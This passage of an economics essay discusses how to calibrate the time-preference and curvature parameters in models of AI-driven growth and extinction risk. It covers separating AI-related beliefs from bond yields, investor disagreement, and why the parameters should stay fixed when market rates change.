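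It can be hard to tell whether a change in yields reflects investors' beliefs about AI or a market friction. Yasmin's report describes a surge in borrowing as well as hopes of higher productivity. AI-related debt issues passed $220 billion in the first eight months of 2026, double the total for all of 2025. If investors want a higher yield simply because they have to absorb so many bonds, yields rise without any change in what bondholders expect from AI. The distinction matters little for fitting ρ, since the modeller should subtract the extra yield in either case, but it matters a great deal for inferring what investors expect from AI.

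### Can ethical parameters avoid the problem?

Economists who prefer prescriptive calibration choose ρ and γ on ethical grounds, so beliefs about AI, true or false, don't affect these parameters. This works for Jones's comparison of two futures, where the question is whether to accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for faster growth. The answer depends on the value of the two futures, and the calculation doesn't use market returns.

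Setting a discount rate from ethical parameters and a growth forecast, instead of from market rates, works less well when a government has to decide how to spend money. Suppose a government's ethical parameters are ρ = 0 and γ = 2, it expects ordinary growth of 2%, and it gives AI no weight. Its discount rate is then 4%, so a project that safely earns 4.5% a year looks worthwhile. But the government could instead pay off debt on which it owes 5%. Over 30 years, a billion dollars grows to $3.7 billion in the project, while using it to pay off debt saves $4.3 billion. Paying off debt would leave the same future people better off, whatever the government's ethical views about them.

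If half a percentage point of the 5% exists because investors believe in AI, the project fails only because of that belief. Without it, the market rate would be 4.5% and the government would be indifferent. Even if the belief is completely mistaken, the government can still earn 5% if it can lock in the rate. If it has to reinvest every year and investors later stop believing in AI, the extra return will disappear.

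A government that expects a larger effect from AI than the market does would reach the opposite conclusion about debt. If it thinks AI adds three percentage points to the discount rate, its own rate is 0% + 4% + 3% = 7%, and borrowing at 5% looks cheap. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* accepts a version of this point from the post it criticises, that people working on catastrophic risks can take advantage of low interest rates to fund their research.

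Ethical parameters also can't predict how people will behave. To forecast how much households will save during an AI boom, a modeller has to estimate their actual tastes from what they do. The same model can use one ρ for predicting behaviour and another for judging the result.

### When investors disagree

So far, A_m has stood for the beliefs of "the market", but investors disagree about AI. In one simple case, there is still a single number to subtract. Suppose all investors have γ = 1 and the same ρ, and can trade freely. Each of them then divides her investments among claims on different future outcomes in proportion to the probability she gives each outcome. The price of a claim therefore reflects an average of everyone's probabilities, weighted by how much each investor consumes today. For small probabilities, the AI component is the same weighted average:

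A_m = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

where A₁ is the component that would exist if everyone agreed with the first investor, and w₁ is her share of total consumption.

Suppose investors who account for a tenth of total consumption have beliefs about AI that would add five percentage points to the interest rate, and everyone else expects nothing from AI. Then A_m is 0.5 points, although no investor holds a belief of that size. Calibrating to a survey of the typical investor would mean assuming that AI has no effect on the rate, so ρ would still include the half point that comes from beliefs about AI.

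The weights can change even if nobody's opinion does. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Halperin mentions a press report that Aschenbrenner's fund had returned 47%. If everyone who believed in AI earned that return while other people's wealth did not change, and consumption rose in proportion to wealth, the believers' share would rise from 10% to 14% and A_m would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 points. A modeller who kept subtracting 0.5 would mistake the extra 0.2 points for a fall in people's patience.

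With other values of γ, the average is not exact, and limits on borrowing distort it further. Believers who have borrowed all they can are unable to move the bond price any further, so the price reflects their beliefs less than it would without those limits. The modeller should then average over the people who are still free to trade, which is close to what Halperin means by the marginal trader. A policy evaluation uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, so it doesn't need this average.

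### When beliefs change

On 15 October 2026, the yield on ordinary 10-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10%, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected, which would normally raise yields. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the fall to fears about what AI would do to growth. If expected inflation did not change, a modeller who refitted ρ that evening would have lowered it by 0.09 percentage points, implying that people had become more patient since the morning. A modeller who held ρ fixed and refitted γ would have lowered γ by 0.045. It is much more plausible that investors' expectations about the economy had changed than that their preferences had.

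Over longer periods, the false changes in taste become large. Roytburg reports that real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. With γ and g₀ fixed, the calibrated ρ would have risen by the same amount. Halperin told both interviewers that rates probably rose mainly because central banks were fighting inflation, in which case neither tastes nor AI caused most of the rise.

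Refitting can also change a model's advice when the modeller has learned nothing new about AI or about what people value. If the 5% rate in the example rose by 0.6 points, as the 10-year TIPS yield did between June and October 2026, refitting ρ would raise the tolerated risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 8.1%, while refitting γ instead would lower it to 4.9%.

A modeller should therefore estimate the taste parameters ρ and γ once, from the period in which investors' beliefs are easiest to establish, and then hold them fixed. Later movements in the interest rate reflect changes in A_m, expected ordinary growth, or premiums and frictions. The modeller may not be able to separate these, but doesn't need to, because with ρ and γ fixed, the catastrophe model needs only the modeller's own estimates of how likely AI is to bring growth or extinction.

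Market news can still change those estimates. A modeller who thinks the traders on 15 October had relevant information should revise the growth that AI would bring, or the values of h and q, and leave ρ unchanged.

Tastes may change over several decades, for example as a population ages. A modeller who suspects such a change should look for evidence outside the bond market, such as changes in how people trade off work against leisure, before adjusting a preference parameter, because a shift in beliefs could explain the same change in interest rates equally well.
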